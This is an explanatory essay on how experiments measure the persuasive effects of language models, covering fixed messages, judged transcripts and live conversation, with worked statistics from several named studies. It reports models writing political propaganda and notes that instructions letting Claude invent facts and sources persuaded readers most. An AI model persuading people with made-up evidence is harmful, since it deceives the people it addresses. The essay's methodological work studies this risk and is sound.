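# How experiments measure the persuasive effects of language models: fixed messages, imagined scenarios and live conversation

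## What these experiments measure and how they are built

A persuasion experiment measures how much a message or conversation changes what people think or do. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write the message or hold the conversation, and since about 2022 researchers have tested how well they do it. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Rogiers, Noels and colleagues, 2024) lists politics, marketing, public health, e-commerce and charitable giving as fields where people already use models to influence attitudes and behaviour. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, run because many people fear that chatbots could soon sway political opinion on a large scale.

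Published studies disagree about whether language models are more or less persuasive than humans. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models*, trace much of the disagreement to differences in the models researchers used, the tasks they gave people and the ways they scored the outcome. Readers therefore need to know how an experiment was run to interpret its results.

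### Belief, attitude, intention and behaviour

Suppose a city plans to charge drivers who enter its centre, and a researcher wants to know whether a language model can persuade residents to support the charge. She could measure a belief, something a resident takes to be true, such as "the charge would cut traffic in the centre by a fifth". She could measure an attitude, a favourable or unfavourable judgement, by asking residents how much they agree with "I support the charge" on a scale from 0 to 100. She could measure an intention, which is a plan to act, such as a plan to vote for the charge in next month's referendum. Or she could measure behaviour, which is the act itself, such as the vote or a signature on a petition, which is easier to observe.

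People's beliefs, attitudes, intentions and actions don't always match. A commuter may accept that the charge would clear the roads but still oppose it because she would have to pay it. Her neighbour may come to support the charge and fully intend to vote for it, but then not vote. The theory of planned behaviour, a model from social psychology that Hölbling and colleagues use as background, explains some of these mismatches. In this model, what people intend and do depends on their attitudes, but also on what they think others approve of and whether they feel able to act. A given change in attitude therefore doesn't produce a fixed change in votes.

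Some researchers simply ask people how convincing a message seems. This measure, called perceived persuasiveness, is a weak substitute for measuring a change of mind, because a resident who already backed the charge may well call a leaflet in its favour convincing. Hölbling and colleagues warn that such ratings can overstate success, and when they pooled earlier experiments they took from each one the outcome closest to a real change in belief or behaviour. Claims that models "persuade" have mostly been about attitudes. Even with this selection, ten of their twelve estimates concern attitudes, and two of those ten rest on ratings of the message. Of the remaining two, one concerns an intention and the other concerns behaviour, measured as the share of people who went along with a persuader during a quiz.

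### Random assignment and the choice of control group

If the city surveyed residents who had chosen to discuss the charge with a chatbot, it could not separate the effect of the chat from the ways those residents probably already differed from everyone else. Researchers avoid this problem through random assignment. A computer randomly places each participant in a treatment group, which is exposed to the persuasion, or a control group, which is not. Before the treatment, the two groups differ only by chance, whether in age, politics or traits that nobody thought to measure. If their average answers differ afterwards, the cause is either the treatment or chance, and researchers can use statistics to estimate how large a difference chance alone would be likely to produce.

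The interpretation of the difference between groups depends on what the control group does. With a no-message control, people only answer the questions, so the difference reflects the arguments but also several minutes spent thinking about traffic and perhaps the novelty of the chatbot. An active control removes some of these other influences. For example, residents in the control group might chat with the same model about gardening for the same length of time, so that the effects of whatever the two chats have in common cancel out. An active control does less to remove demand effects, which are changes in answers that come from participants guessing what the researcher wants. Someone who has just heard ten arguments for a charge can guess this more easily than someone who has been discussing gardening.

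Other experiments compare the model with a human. The second group reads a text by a person, or talks to one, and the difference between the groups measures whether the model persuades better than the human did. Hölbling and colleagues found seven studies of this kind, with 17,422 participants, and their pooled difference was almost exactly zero (0.02 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09). The difference would be zero if model and human had each moved people by ten points, and also if neither had moved anybody, so this result does not show that models fail to persuade. To tell these cases apart, researchers need a third group that meets no persuasion at all. The first experiment in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) has a chatbot group, a human group and a placebo group ("placebo" is a common name for an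 active control).

The comparison with humans also depends on who the humans are. An online volunteer who writes a paragraph quickly is easier to match than a professional campaigner, so "as persuasive as a person" means little unless the researchers say who the person was. Hölbling and colleagues calculated that about three quarters of the variation among the estimates they pooled reflects real differences between the experiments rather than sampling noise.

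### The size of an effect

The basic quantity throughout this literature is a subtraction:

**persuasive effect = mean outcome if treated − mean outcome if control**

Each resident has two possible answers, the one she would give after the persuasion and the one she would give without it. Researchers only ever see one of them, so they can't calculate the effect on a single person. But random assignment makes the control group's average a fair estimate of what the treated group would have answered without the persuasion, so researchers can estimate the average effect. Hackenburg and colleagues define their effect this way, as average opinion after the conversation minus average opinion in a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

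An invented case shows how the arithmetic goes. Take 400 residents, half of them assigned to the persuasion. Afterwards the control group's support for the charge averages 50 on the 0–100 scale and the treated group's averages 58. The standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers spread around their average, is 27. There are three common ways to report this:

- In points: 58 − 50 = 8 points.
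- Relative to the control group: 8 ÷ 50 = 0.16, so support is 16% higher.
- In standard deviations: 8 ÷ 27 ≈ 0.3.

All of these figures describe the same answers from the same residents, so the 16% is no larger an effect than the 8 points, though it sounds twice as large. Relative figures also depend on the starting point. If the two averages had been 20 and 28, the same 8 points would have been a 40% increase in support. The figure in standard deviations depends on how much residents disagree to begin with. In a town of like-minded residents, with a standard deviation of 16, the same 8 points would be half a standard deviation.

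Researchers accept this because standard deviations let them compare experiments that used different scales. Hölbling and colleagues had to combine five-point scales, a 101-point scale and a yes/no outcome. None of the studies reported a standardised effect, so the team calculated Hedges' *g* for each one. This is the difference in means divided by the standard deviation, with a slight correction for small samples.

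Percentages that compare two effects with each other are easier to misread. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, models instructed to supply facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.60 points, while models given only a basic instruction to be persuasive moved it by 8.34. The paper correctly calls the first group 27% more persuasive, but that percentage is relative to the smaller effect. The difference is a little over 2 points on the 100-point opinion scale.

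For yes/no outcomes, a percentage point means one person in every hundred. If 5% of the control group and 7% of the treated group sign a petition, the effect is 2 percentage points. The same difference can also be accurately reported as a 40% relative increase in signatures.

Finally, a researcher cannot tell from the two averages alone how an average shift of 8 points was spread across residents. Every resident may have moved by 8 points, or one in five may have moved by 40 while the rest did not move. The second pattern could matter more in a referendum, where a few large shifts can move people from one side to the other.

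### Measuring once or twice

In a post-only design, researchers measure the outcome once, after the treatment. In a pre-post design, they ask the same people before and after, which makes the estimated effect more precise. With 200 residents in each group and a standard deviation of 27, the standard error of the difference, the typical size of its chance error, is 27 × √(1/200 + 1/200) = 2.7 points. The 95% confidence interval around the effect of 8 then runs from about 2.7 to 13.3, so the true effect could be very small or quite large. Most of that uncertainty arises because residents held different views before anyone tried to persuade them. If first and second answers correlate at 0.8, adjusting for the first answer multiplies the standard error by √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 and narrows the interval to roughly 4.8 to 11.2. A post-only experiment would need about 550 people in each group to be as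 precise.

Asking people for their views beforehand may bias the results. People who have just put their support at 40 may stick to 40 afterwards to look consistent, and the first question may reveal what the experiment is about. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021) compared experimental designs to test this in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*. According to the abstract of the preprint, *Increasing Precision in Survey Experiments Without Introducing Bias*, repeated measurement raised precision substantially across six studies and introduced little or no bias. A larger partial replication ran six classic political science experiments on three samples of American adults, 13,163 people in all, and concluded that repeated measurement is better for most survey experiments (*Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*).

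This is good evidence for ordinary survey experiments, but it is less direct for a ten-minute argument with a chatbot, where participants may feel that they are defending the answer they gave at the start. *Balancing Precision and Retention in Experimental Design* also points out that the expected gain in precision assumes that the design does not reduce the sample. Longer questionnaires give people more chances to leave, and if some kinds of people leave more readily than others, the results may be biased, which is a worse problem than a wide confidence interval.

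An experiment that asks people the same question before and after the persuasion still needs a control group. Suppose the treated residents went from 49 to 58, while the control group went from 49 to 50 over the same half hour, perhaps because the first question set people thinking. The persuasion then accounts for 8 of the treated group's 9 points, since 1 point of the rise would have happened without it.

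### The three designs

The points so far apply whatever the participant reads or does. The experiments fall into three designs, which can be told apart by who produces the words the participant encounters and whether the participant can affect them.

In a **fixed-message design** (also called static), a model writes the whole text before the participant sees it. For example, a resident reads a 200-word case for the city's charge and then rates her support. If she works nights, when no buses run, she cannot tell the model and get a reply. Researchers may personalize the message by giving the model her age and party beforehand, but the text does not change once she starts to read.

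In a **scenario design**, the participant responds to a conversation she does not take part in. She might read a transcript, with both sides supplied by someone else or by a script, in which a chatbot urges a driver named Sam to support the charge. She then judges whether Sam would change his mind, or says what she would do in his place. In some versions there is no transcript, and she imagines the conversation from a description. She reports a judgement or a prediction, and the person whose mind is supposed to change (the persuadee) is Sam or an imagined version of herself.

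In a **live-conversation design** (also called interactive), the resident types that she works nights, and the model might reply by proposing an exemption after ten in the evening. The model's messages therefore depend on what she writes. Participants in the experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues exchanged two to ten turns with a model.

In *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) stress that researchers who use live conversation control almost everything except the treatment itself. They choose the model and write its instructions, but the rest of the conversation depends on how the model and the participant respond to each other. Wardle and colleagues examined the transcripts of the 2024 "DebunkBot" experiment, in which Costello, Pennycook and Rand had a chatbot argue against conspiracy theories that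 participants believed. The chatbot produced 1,401,466 words from one paragraph of instructions.

Some formats are close to the line between fixed text and conversation. Wardle and colleagues mention the "Fake News" game, an earlier tool that teaches players to recognise misinformation. The game responds to players' choices, but it uses a decision tree with a limited set of replies, all fixed in advance. In that respect, it is closer to a fixed text with several branches than to a conversation.

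Researchers can choose the outcome measure and the control group independently of the design. For example, they can follow a live conversation with only a rating of how convincing the chatbot was, or follow a fixed message with a real request for money.

### Internal, external and ecological validity

An experiment has **internal validity** if the treatment caused the difference between its groups. Random assignment is the main way to ensure this, but the comparison is often weakened by lopsided attrition, where more people drop out of one group than the other. **External validity** concerns whether the effect would hold for other people, topics, models or times. The evidence on this is thin because all seven studies that Hölbling and colleagues pooled recruited participants through the online panels Prolific, Lucid and MTurk, mostly in the United States.

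**Ecological validity**, a narrower concept, is the degree to which an experiment's setting, task and stakes match those in which the behaviour normally occurs. Residents usually encounter arguments about a traffic charge in a news feed or in conversation at home, among distractions and with a vote coming up, whereas in the experiment they encounter them in a survey window and are paid to take part. An experiment can do well on one of these two kinds of validity and badly on the other. For example, a study within one city's real referendum campaign would be highly realistic but might tell us little about any other city.

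People also confuse two kinds of realism. Social psychologists use "mundane realism" for how much an experiment looks like ordinary life, and "psychological realism" for whether participants think, care and argue as they would outside it. A convincing imitation of a news site has mundane realism, but little psychological realism if a bored participant skims it. The conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues staged are closer to the opposite. The setting was artificial, but participants stayed for an average of seven turns and nine minutes, even though they had earned their fee after two turns. The researchers take this as a sign that people were engaged, which seems fair, although it cannot show that the same people would start such a conversation unpaid.

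### How the early literature divides

The revised survey by Rogiers and colleagues covers work from January 2022 to October 2025. Fixed, one-way messages dominate that work, and few studies follow up to see whether an effect lasted. Hölbling and colleagues collected a smaller set, limited to experiments with a human comparison that they could find by May 2025. It also has more estimates from fixed messages (seven) than from live conversation (five).

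Five of those seven fixed-message estimates come from GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, while all the live-conversation estimates come from GPT-4 or a Claude 3 model. Comparing the older fixed-message results with the newer conversational ones therefore partly means comparing weaker models with stronger ones.

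## Experiments with fixed AI-written messages

In a fixed-message experiment, the researcher decides what the texts will argue, has a model write them, chooses which to keep and randomly assigns one to each participant. All of these decisions can change the size of the effect she reports.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) used this design in *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* to test whether bigger models write more persuasive political messages. In April and May 2024 they recruited 25,982 American adults and showed most of them one message of 150 to 250 words, written by one of 24 models. Hackenburg and Tappin also led the separate conversation experiments described earlier.

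### Building the experiment

An experiment can detect persuasion only if participants' attitudes have room to change. Hackenburg and colleagues took ten policy stances from an earlier experiment, such as abolishing the electoral college and requiring people to work to receive Medicaid, the public health insurance for Americans on low incomes. The earlier data showed that messages could change people's views on these issues, and that neither party's supporters were already so strongly for or against a stance that their answers had no room to change. In *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025) selected participants instead. Two of their three studies excluded anyone whose support for the policy was already above 95 out of 100. These choices are sensible, but the resulting average effects are probably larger than the same texts would have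 on other issues or people.

Researchers then generate the texts. A model gives a different answer each time it receives the same instruction, so Bai and colleagues could use one request, for about 200 words in favour of a public smoking ban, to collect 50 different messages from GPT-3. Small changes in the wording of an instruction can also change what a model writes. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore used three slightly different instructions for each combination of 24 models and 10 issues, which gave them 720 messages.

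Some of these texts will be bad, because weak models drift off topic or argue for the wrong side. Researchers should keep these failures in the sample if they want to know how well a model writes unaided, but remove them if they want to know what a campaign could achieve with the model, since campaign staff would read a leaflet before printing it. Hackenburg and colleagues kept every message and scored it from 0 to 3, with one point each for being legible, staying on topic and arguing for the correct side. Two of the researchers first scored 200 messages by hand. GPT-4 agreed with the human scores 96% of the time, and it then scored the whole set.

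Experiments should account for message length, because a longer message has room for more arguments, but length is hard to match. Bai and colleagues gave their human writers and their models the same instructions, yet the models' texts were almost a fifth longer (189 words versus 158 in the smoking study, and 285 versus 242 in a study on assault weapons).

A computer then assigns the readers. In the 24-model experiment, it first drew an issue for each participant, then placed them in the AI group (75% of people), a group that read a human-written message (5%) or a control group that read nothing (20%). For each person in the AI group, it then drew one of four size classes, a model within that class and one of that model's three messages on the person's issue. Because it drew the size class first, the two largest commercial models, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4-Turbo, together got as many readers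 as the 14 smallest models combined. These probabilities imply about 12 readers for each message from a small model and about 81 for each message from the two commercial models.

Control conditions differ between experiments. Bai and colleagues gave their control group a text on an unrelated subject, such as the history of skiing. Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, used the same people in the control and treatment conditions. Each respondent rated claims on four randomly chosen topics without reading anything about them, then read articles on two other topics and rated the claims in those articles.

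Finally, participants report how much they agree. Hackenburg and colleagues asked four questions about the issue on 0–100 scales, only after the message. Bai and colleagues asked five, both before and after the message. Averaging several answers gives a steadier measure than a single answer, which makes it easier to detect an effect of only a few points.

### Early results: propaganda written by GPT-3

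Goldstein and colleagues ran their survey in December 2021, about a year before ChatGPT appeared. They started from six real articles that journalists or researchers had traced to covert campaigns, probably aligned with the Russian or Iranian state. For each topic, they gave GPT-3 one or two sentences containing the article's main point and three propaganda articles on other subjects as examples of style. They collected three new articles per topic and discarded outputs only if they were too short or too long. The 8,221 American respondents rated claims such as "Saudi Arabia committed to help fund the US–Mexico border wall".

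Among people who had read no article on a topic, 24.4% agreed with the claim, compared with 43.5% of those who read a GPT-3 article and 47.4% of those who read the original propaganda.

The GPT-3 articles therefore raised agreement by 19.1 percentage points. But nearly a quarter of people would have agreed anyway, and no article could convert them. The **persuasion rate** takes this into account by dividing the gain by the share of people who were available to be won:

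**persuasion rate = (agreement if treated − agreement if control) ÷ (100 − agreement if control)**

For GPT-3 this is (43.5 − 24.4) ÷ (100 − 24.4) = 19.1 ÷ 75.6, or about 25%. For the original articles it is about 30%. The measure helps compare claims that start with different levels of support. Rises from 10% to 20% and from 70% to 80% are both gains of 10 percentage points, but the first means that one in nine of the people who did not already agree were persuaded, and the second means that one in three were.

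The calculation assumes that the article dissuaded nobody who would otherwise have agreed. If it did dissuade some of them, it must have converted more than 25% of those who would not have agreed to produce the same net gain. The rate also depends on which answers the researchers count as agreement. A move from "neither agree nor disagree" to "agree" counts as a conversion, but a move from strong disagreement to neutrality doesn't.

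Persuading a quarter of the people who would not otherwise have agreed is a large effect for a text of a few hundred words, and the choice of claims probably explains much of it. Few Americans are likely to have had a settled view on whether Saudi Arabia had promised money for the border wall. Participants read an article that took a position on this, then rated their agreement with its main point. Goldstein and colleagues also acknowledge that their procedure may have favoured GPT-3 over the original propaganda, because the model's text and the survey question were both based on the researchers' reading of each article's main point.

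Human selection improved the results. Two of the 18 GPT-3 articles never made the intended claim, and without them average agreement rose to 45.6%. When the researchers also wrote cleaner instructions and counted only the best of the three articles on each topic, agreement reached 52.7%, higher than for the real propaganda. That figure is probably too high, because the researchers used the same survey answers to pick the best articles and to score them. Some articles will have been picked because their readers happened to be more inclined to agree. Showing the chosen articles to new people would give a fairer estimate.

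A later study, *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025), tested real propaganda from DC Weekly, a fake American news site with links to Russia that began rewriting its stories with GPT-3 in September 2023. The researchers showed 880 Americans articles about the war in Ukraine, ten from before the change and ten from after it. Both sets raised agreement with the articles' claims. The older articles raised it slightly more, but the difference was not statistically significant, and with only 20 articles the study could easily have missed a small difference. The increase in output was clearer. After the change, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as it had in its busier period beforehand. AI may help propagandists mainly by letting them publish more, even if no single article is more convincing.

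### Policy messages and the first comparison with lay writers

Bai and colleagues tested messages about policies that Americans argue about, rather than unfamiliar claims. Their paper came out in July 2025, but they ran the experiments in November and December 2022 with GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so the results apply to an early generation of models. The effects below are in points on a 0-to-100 scale of support, compared with people who read the unrelated text, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

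| Policy | Participants | Effect of AI messages | Effect of human messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public smoking ban | 1,203 | 3.62 (1.92 to 5.32) | 3.36 (1.67 to 5.05) |
| Assault weapons ban | 2,016 | 1.81 (0.69 to 2.93) | 2.35 (1.23 to 3.47) |
| One of four: carbon tax, child tax credit, paid parental leave, automatic voter registration | 1,610 | 3.15 (2.31 to 3.99) | not tested |

The models did about as well as the human writers, who were ordinary survey participants competing for a $100 bonus. Another group read AI messages that other people had picked as the most promising of five. Across the first two studies, these messages moved readers 0.94 points more than unselected ones (interval −0.01 to 1.88), so picking may help a little.

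Democrats moved more than Republicans in response to the AI messages. This could mean that Democrats are easier to persuade, but the texts argued only in favour of the two bans, so they may have pushed Democrats in a direction they were already inclined to go. An experiment would need messages on both sides of each issue to separate the two explanations.

### An early test by a developer

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* in April 2024. Its researchers expected entrenched opinions to be hard to shift, so they chose 28 less polarised topics, such as the regulation of emotional AI companions, and wrote a claim for each side, 56 in all. The 3,832 participants rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read an argument of about 250 words for it and then rated their support again. Five Claude models wrote arguments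 under four instructions, one of which allowed them to invent facts and sources.

Among both compact and large models, newer generations persuaded readers more than older ones. Claude 3 Opus, the newest large model, did not differ significantly in persuasiveness from the human writers, who were not experts in persuasion. The instruction that allowed invented facts was the most effective overall. Most readers either gave the same rating twice or raised it by one point, and the researchers suspected that the first rating had anchored the second.

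The weakest part of the study is its control group, which read arguments against undisputed facts, such as the freezing point of water. Their ratings hardly changed, which shows that people were not clicking at random, but not how far ratings of an unfamiliar policy would have drifted without any argument, or how far readers moved because they thought they were supposed to. People who know the temperature at which water freezes have no reason to change their ratings, and they feel little pressure to look persuadable when the argument is absurd. A better control group would have rated the same 56 claims twice, with an unrelated text in between.

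### Model size and diminishing returns

The 24-model experiment shows in the most detail how persuasiveness depends on the model. Hackenburg and colleagues measured size by the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. They tested 22 open models with between 70 million and 72 billion parameters, and gave them all the same extra training in following instructions so that differences in this training would not distort the comparison. They also tested GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, whose sizes are secret, and assumed that each had 300 billion parameters.

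A message from a model of average size moved readers by 5.77 points on the 0–100 scale (95% interval 4.07 to 7.48). Each increase of one unit in the natural logarithm of the parameter count went with 1.26 more points, or about 2.9 points for a tenfold increase in size. The researchers describe this as diminishing returns, since going from 70 to 700 billion parameters brings the same gain as going from 7 to 70 billion but requires adding ten times as many parameters. In direct comparisons, neither commercial model was significantly more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters.

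The flattening is well supported within the range of model sizes tested, but forecasts for larger models are less certain. The researchers also tried other curves, and the one that fitted best flattens faster than the logarithm. It predicts that a model with 3 trillion parameters would gain less than 1 point over one with 300 billion, where the logarithmic curve predicts 2.9. A power law, which flattens more slowly, would allow larger future gains, perhaps as much as 5 points. When the researchers fitted each curve without one of the models and then predicted that model's result, the average errors were very close, at 1.40 points for the best-fitting curve, 1.47 for the logarithm and 1.51 for the power law. Other measures of fit favoured the first curve more clearly.

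The scores for legibility, topic and side may explain why the curve flattens. Models that averaged 2 or less out of 3 had no estimated effect on readers, while the two commercial models had perfect scores. After the researchers adjusted for these scores, size no longer significantly predicted persuasiveness. Bigger models may therefore have been more persuasive largely because they reliably wrote a coherent text for the right side. Once a model always does this, making it bigger can't improve it further in this respect. Hackenburg and colleagues treat this explanation as a possibility, since they did not assign the scores at random and some other quality of larger models could be responsible. An experimenter who had screened out the failed messages at the start would probably have found a much weaker relationship between size and persuasion.

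These results don't conflict with Anthropic's finding that newer Claude models were more persuasive, because model generations differ in training as well as size. They also don't establish a limit on how persuasive later models can be. The researchers didn't train any of the models to persuade, and they say that such training could raise that limit. Chen, Kalla and Le note in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* that the experiment included no model released after 2024.

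### Why one message per model is not enough

Suppose the city with the planned traffic charge tests one leaflet by model A and one by model B, with 1,000 readers each. Leaflet A raises support by 9 points and leaflet B by 5. With the standard deviation of 27 used earlier, the chance error in that difference is about 1.2 points, so leaflet A is almost certainly more persuasive than leaflet B. But model A may not be the more persuasive model, because this leaflet may be better than the ones it usually writes.

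The 24-model experiment makes it possible to estimate how much luck matters. Hackenburg and colleagues analysed the effect of each message as a sum of parts:

**effect of a message = overall average + model size + issue + model + message + chance error**

The researchers treated issues, models and messages as random draws and estimated how much persuasive effects varied across each. The standard deviation was 3.42 points for individual messages, 2.32 for issues and 0.98 for differences between models that size did not explain. Persuasive effects therefore varied far more among one model's messages on the same issue than among models of the same size.

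If two models are equally persuasive on average, the difference between the effects of one message from each has a standard deviation of √2 × 3.42, or about 4.8 points. The city's gap of 4 points is less than one standard deviation. Recruiting 10,000 more readers would only measure the same two leaflets more precisely, whereas testing more leaflets would reduce the variation that comes from which messages each model happens to write. With 30 messages per model, as in the 24-model experiment, that standard deviation falls to 4.8 ÷ √30, or about 0.9 points.

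Treating messages as random draws also makes them a sample of everything the model might have written in response to those instructions, and the confidence interval then accounts for how results would vary from one sample to another. Goldstein and colleagues used a simpler method. They gave each article equal weight and calculated uncertainty from the variation among respondents, so their interval applies only to the 18 articles they tested and would be wider if it covered new ones. Their results for individual articles suggest that this difference matters, because one of the three GPT-3 articles on Syrian oil and two of the three on the border wall did significantly worse than the originals.

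An experiment can have few readers per message if it has many messages. Anthropic had three people rate each argument, and Bai and colleagues had about six readers for each of their 50 AI messages on smoking. Both could estimate an average across texts, but could learn little about any single one.

Researchers also need to sample human messages, and they have often done this less carefully. The 24-model experiment used ten human messages, one per issue, all of which earlier research had found persuasive. Its finding that no model significantly beat the human benchmark therefore applies to those ten messages. Bai and colleagues' first two studies each used messages from 50 amateur writers, which are a better basis for conclusions about ordinary people.

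### Why a text cannot show which feature worked

Random assignment lets researchers measure a message's effect on readers, but not which of its features caused that effect. Bai and colleagues compared the language of their AI and human messages and found many differences. The AI messages were longer, with more long words and a higher score for analytic language (83 against 59). They almost never used "I", whereas the human writers sometimes drew on their own lives. Readers also thought the AI messages came from writers who were better informed, more logical and less angry. Any of these differences could have made the AI messages more or less persuasive, and some may have cancelled each other out.

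Bai and colleagues found that readers who saw the author as logical and well informed tended to be more persuaded. But the experiments did not randomly assign these impressions, so readers may have judged the author logical because they had been persuaded. The researchers therefore advise caution about these results.

Asking a model for two versions of a message, one with statistics and one without, may not isolate the effect of the statistics. The version with statistics will usually be longer and more formal, and it may make a different argument, because some arguments have no statistics to cite. *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments* (2026) describes this as a general problem with text, since changing one feature can also change the topic and the meaning. For example, when the site DC Weekly adopted AI, it also began to copy from different sources, including Fox News, so a comparison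 of its articles from before and after reflects both changes.

Statisticians have proposed ways to adjust for the unwanted differences. *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes a method in which an open model writes each text, or repeats an existing one word for word, while researchers record the internal numbers from which it produces the words. These numbers encode everything about the text, including its length and other features that accompany the one under study, which lets researchers compare texts that are otherwise alike.

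The method needs texts with and without the feature that are otherwise similar. If every message with statistics is long and every message without them is short, no calculation can separate the effect of statistics from the effect of length. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) explains that a very detailed description of the texts makes this problem worse. Such a description also reveals perfectly which texts have the feature, so no text with the feature has a true match without it. Researchers therefore have to remove the information about the feature from the description while keeping the rest.

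An experiment can test whether model A's leaflets work better than model B's even if they differ in length and tone, because those features are part of what each model supplies. Attributing the result to one feature, such as the use of facts or a calm tone, is harder.

### What the design captures and what it leaves out

Everyone assigned to a given fixed message reads the same words. Other researchers can inspect those words, rerun the experiment with new readers, or score the texts for features that nobody had thought of at the time. Hackenburg and colleagues published all 720 of their messages. Each participant needs only a few minutes and the messages are generated beforehand, which made it possible for one experiment to compare 24 models. Few people leave partway through. In that experiment, only 188 participants who passed the attention check failed to finish.

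Readers can't reply to a fixed message, so these experiments can't measure any persuasive effect of responding to what a person says. Researchers have since directly compared fixed messages with conversations to see how much this matters.

For some questions, it is not a problem that readers get no reply. Hackenburg and colleagues say their messages represent social media posts, adverts, emails, pamphlets and short opinion articles, which people also normally read without getting a reply. Goldstein and colleagues' articles closely match pages on fake news sites, since half of the comparison came from real ones. The main difference from ordinary life is that participants see one message in isolation. A propagandist could publish many articles that repeat one claim, which might have a larger effect than one article. In an election campaign, opponents would reply with their own messages.

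Participants also don't choose whether to read the message, whereas most people who receive a leaflet throw it away. Suppose a leaflet raises support by 6 points in an experiment, and the city then posts it and one household in ten reads it. Average support across all households would rise by 0.6 points if those readers responded as the paid participants did. But they may well be the residents who already have a firm opinion about the charge.

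## Imagined dialogues, judged transcripts and simulated participants

People who read a fixed message can't reply to it. Researchers can include replies without running a live conversation by writing both sides of an exchange in advance, or having software generate them, and then asking someone outside the exchange about it. Everyone can then judge the same words, including the objections and the responses to them. The drawback is that an observer, a reader, an imagined self or a second model replaces the real person who would be persuaded in a real exchange.

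Researchers have to make different assumptions to draw conclusions about real persuasion from each stand-in. The table uses the earlier example of Sam, the driver whom a chatbot urges to support the city's traffic charge.

| Stand-in for Sam | What researchers hold fixed | What they ask | What they must assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| An observer | The whole dialogue | How convincing was the chatbot? | Observers can tell what would move Sam |
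| A reader of advice given to someone else | The advice | What is your own view now? | People react to overheard advice as they would to advice they had sought |
| Someone who imagines being Sam | The situation and the chatbot's words | What would you do? | People can predict their own reactions without the real stakes |
| A second language model | A personal profile and a set of instructions | The questionnaire a person would fill in | The model's answers change as a person's would |

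### A robot, a reluctant patient and 27 observers

Vonschallen, Häusler and colleagues (2026), in *Never say never*, studied how a persuasive chatbot's behaviour depends on the information in its instructions. They scripted the human side of the dialogue and had ChatGPT-3.5 write the chatbot's replies, whereas earlier researchers had mostly fixed the machine's messages and observed how people reacted.

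The model played a social robot that arrives to take a patient to physiotherapy. The patient had the same four lines in every dialogue: he was not in the mood, then still not up for it, then his knee hurt, and finally he felt as if he had the flu. The researchers entered these lines one at a time, which gave them five robot messages per dialogue. They produced 14 dialogues, each from a different set of instructions. Some instructions told the model to be expressive or assertive, and some gave the patient's age (85) and former job, the time of day, or a description of what physiotherapy can do. Because the patient's lines were fixed, the dialogues could differ only because of the instructions or chance in what the model wrote. The researchers reduced this chance variation with a setting that makes the model's word choices less random.

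The first part of the study examines only what the model wrote, so it doesn't require a person to persuade. In all 14 dialogues, the model stopped pressing once the patient mentioned the flu. After the patient complained about the knee, it usually suggested that an adjusted session might help, although its instructions didn't mention that the clinic offered one. In four dialogues it already offered alternatives after the second refusal, whereas physiotherapists and caregivers had told the team that a robot should ideally try three times before giving up. The team had only one dialogue for each set of instructions, so they could see that the model did these things but couldn't estimate how often it would do them.

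The script also has drawbacks. In one dialogue, the robot accepts the second refusal and tells the patient that it is all right not to go. The patient then mentions his knee, as if the robot were still urging him to go. And because his lines are fixed, he can never agree to go, however good the argument. The transcripts therefore can't show whether the robot would have succeeded.

Vonschallen and colleagues asked observers to rate the robot's messages instead. In July 2024, 27 adults in Switzerland read five of the dialogues in random order and rated all 25 robot messages on eight statements, which took 58 minutes on average. Seven statements concerned how assertive and expressive the message was, and the other measured persuasion: "If I were in this position, I would have been convinced by the robot."

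The more assertive a message seemed, the more convincing observers found it. A message rated one standard deviation higher on assertiveness tended to score 0.735 standard deviations higher on persuasion, compared with 0.175 for expressiveness. Instructions to be expressive or assertive raised rated persuasiveness by 0.288 through perceived assertiveness and expressiveness, and information about the patient's age and job raised it by 0.121. Information about the time of day and the benefits of physiotherapy made no significant difference, perhaps because the model's training data already covered the benefits.

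Some of this pattern probably comes from the questionnaire. One of the four statements that make up the assertiveness score is that the message is motivating, and rating a message as motivating is close to rating it as persuasive. The result for the patient's age and job is also weaker than the indirect effect alone suggests. The estimated direct effect was slightly negative (−0.064, far from significant), so the two add up to only about 0.06.

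The small number of dialogues is a larger problem. The 27 observers supplied 675 ratings, but they all read the same five texts, and the findings about the patient's background and about context each depend on a single dialogue. As with one leaflet per model, adding readers wouldn't show whether another dialogue from the same instructions would have scored differently. To check this, the team generated each dialogue another 100 times and compared the wording with the originals, on a measure where 1 means the same words in the same proportions. New versions from ChatGPT-3.5 scored between 0.64 and 0.73, compared with about 0.30 for text generated from a bare instruction to persuade. The dialogues therefore use fairly typical words for their instructions, but two texts can share most of their words and still differ in how well they persuade.

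Observers also had to imagine a position far from their own. They were 36 years old on average, and nobody had told them that the patient was 85. All of them had had physiotherapy, and 26 of the 27 described the experience as positive. A reluctant patient in a care home may be much harder to convince. The question is also unclear for the last message of each dialogue, which accounts for one in five ratings. In that message the robot responds to the flu and is no longer trying to get the patient to the session, so an observer who says she would have been convinced could mean that she would have agreed to rest.

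Vonschallen and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only perceived persuasiveness and that it is unclear whether anyone would have been persuaded. They recommend that future studies use video to make the situation easier to imagine, but observers would still have to guess how they would react to the robot.

### Why a convincing text may move nobody

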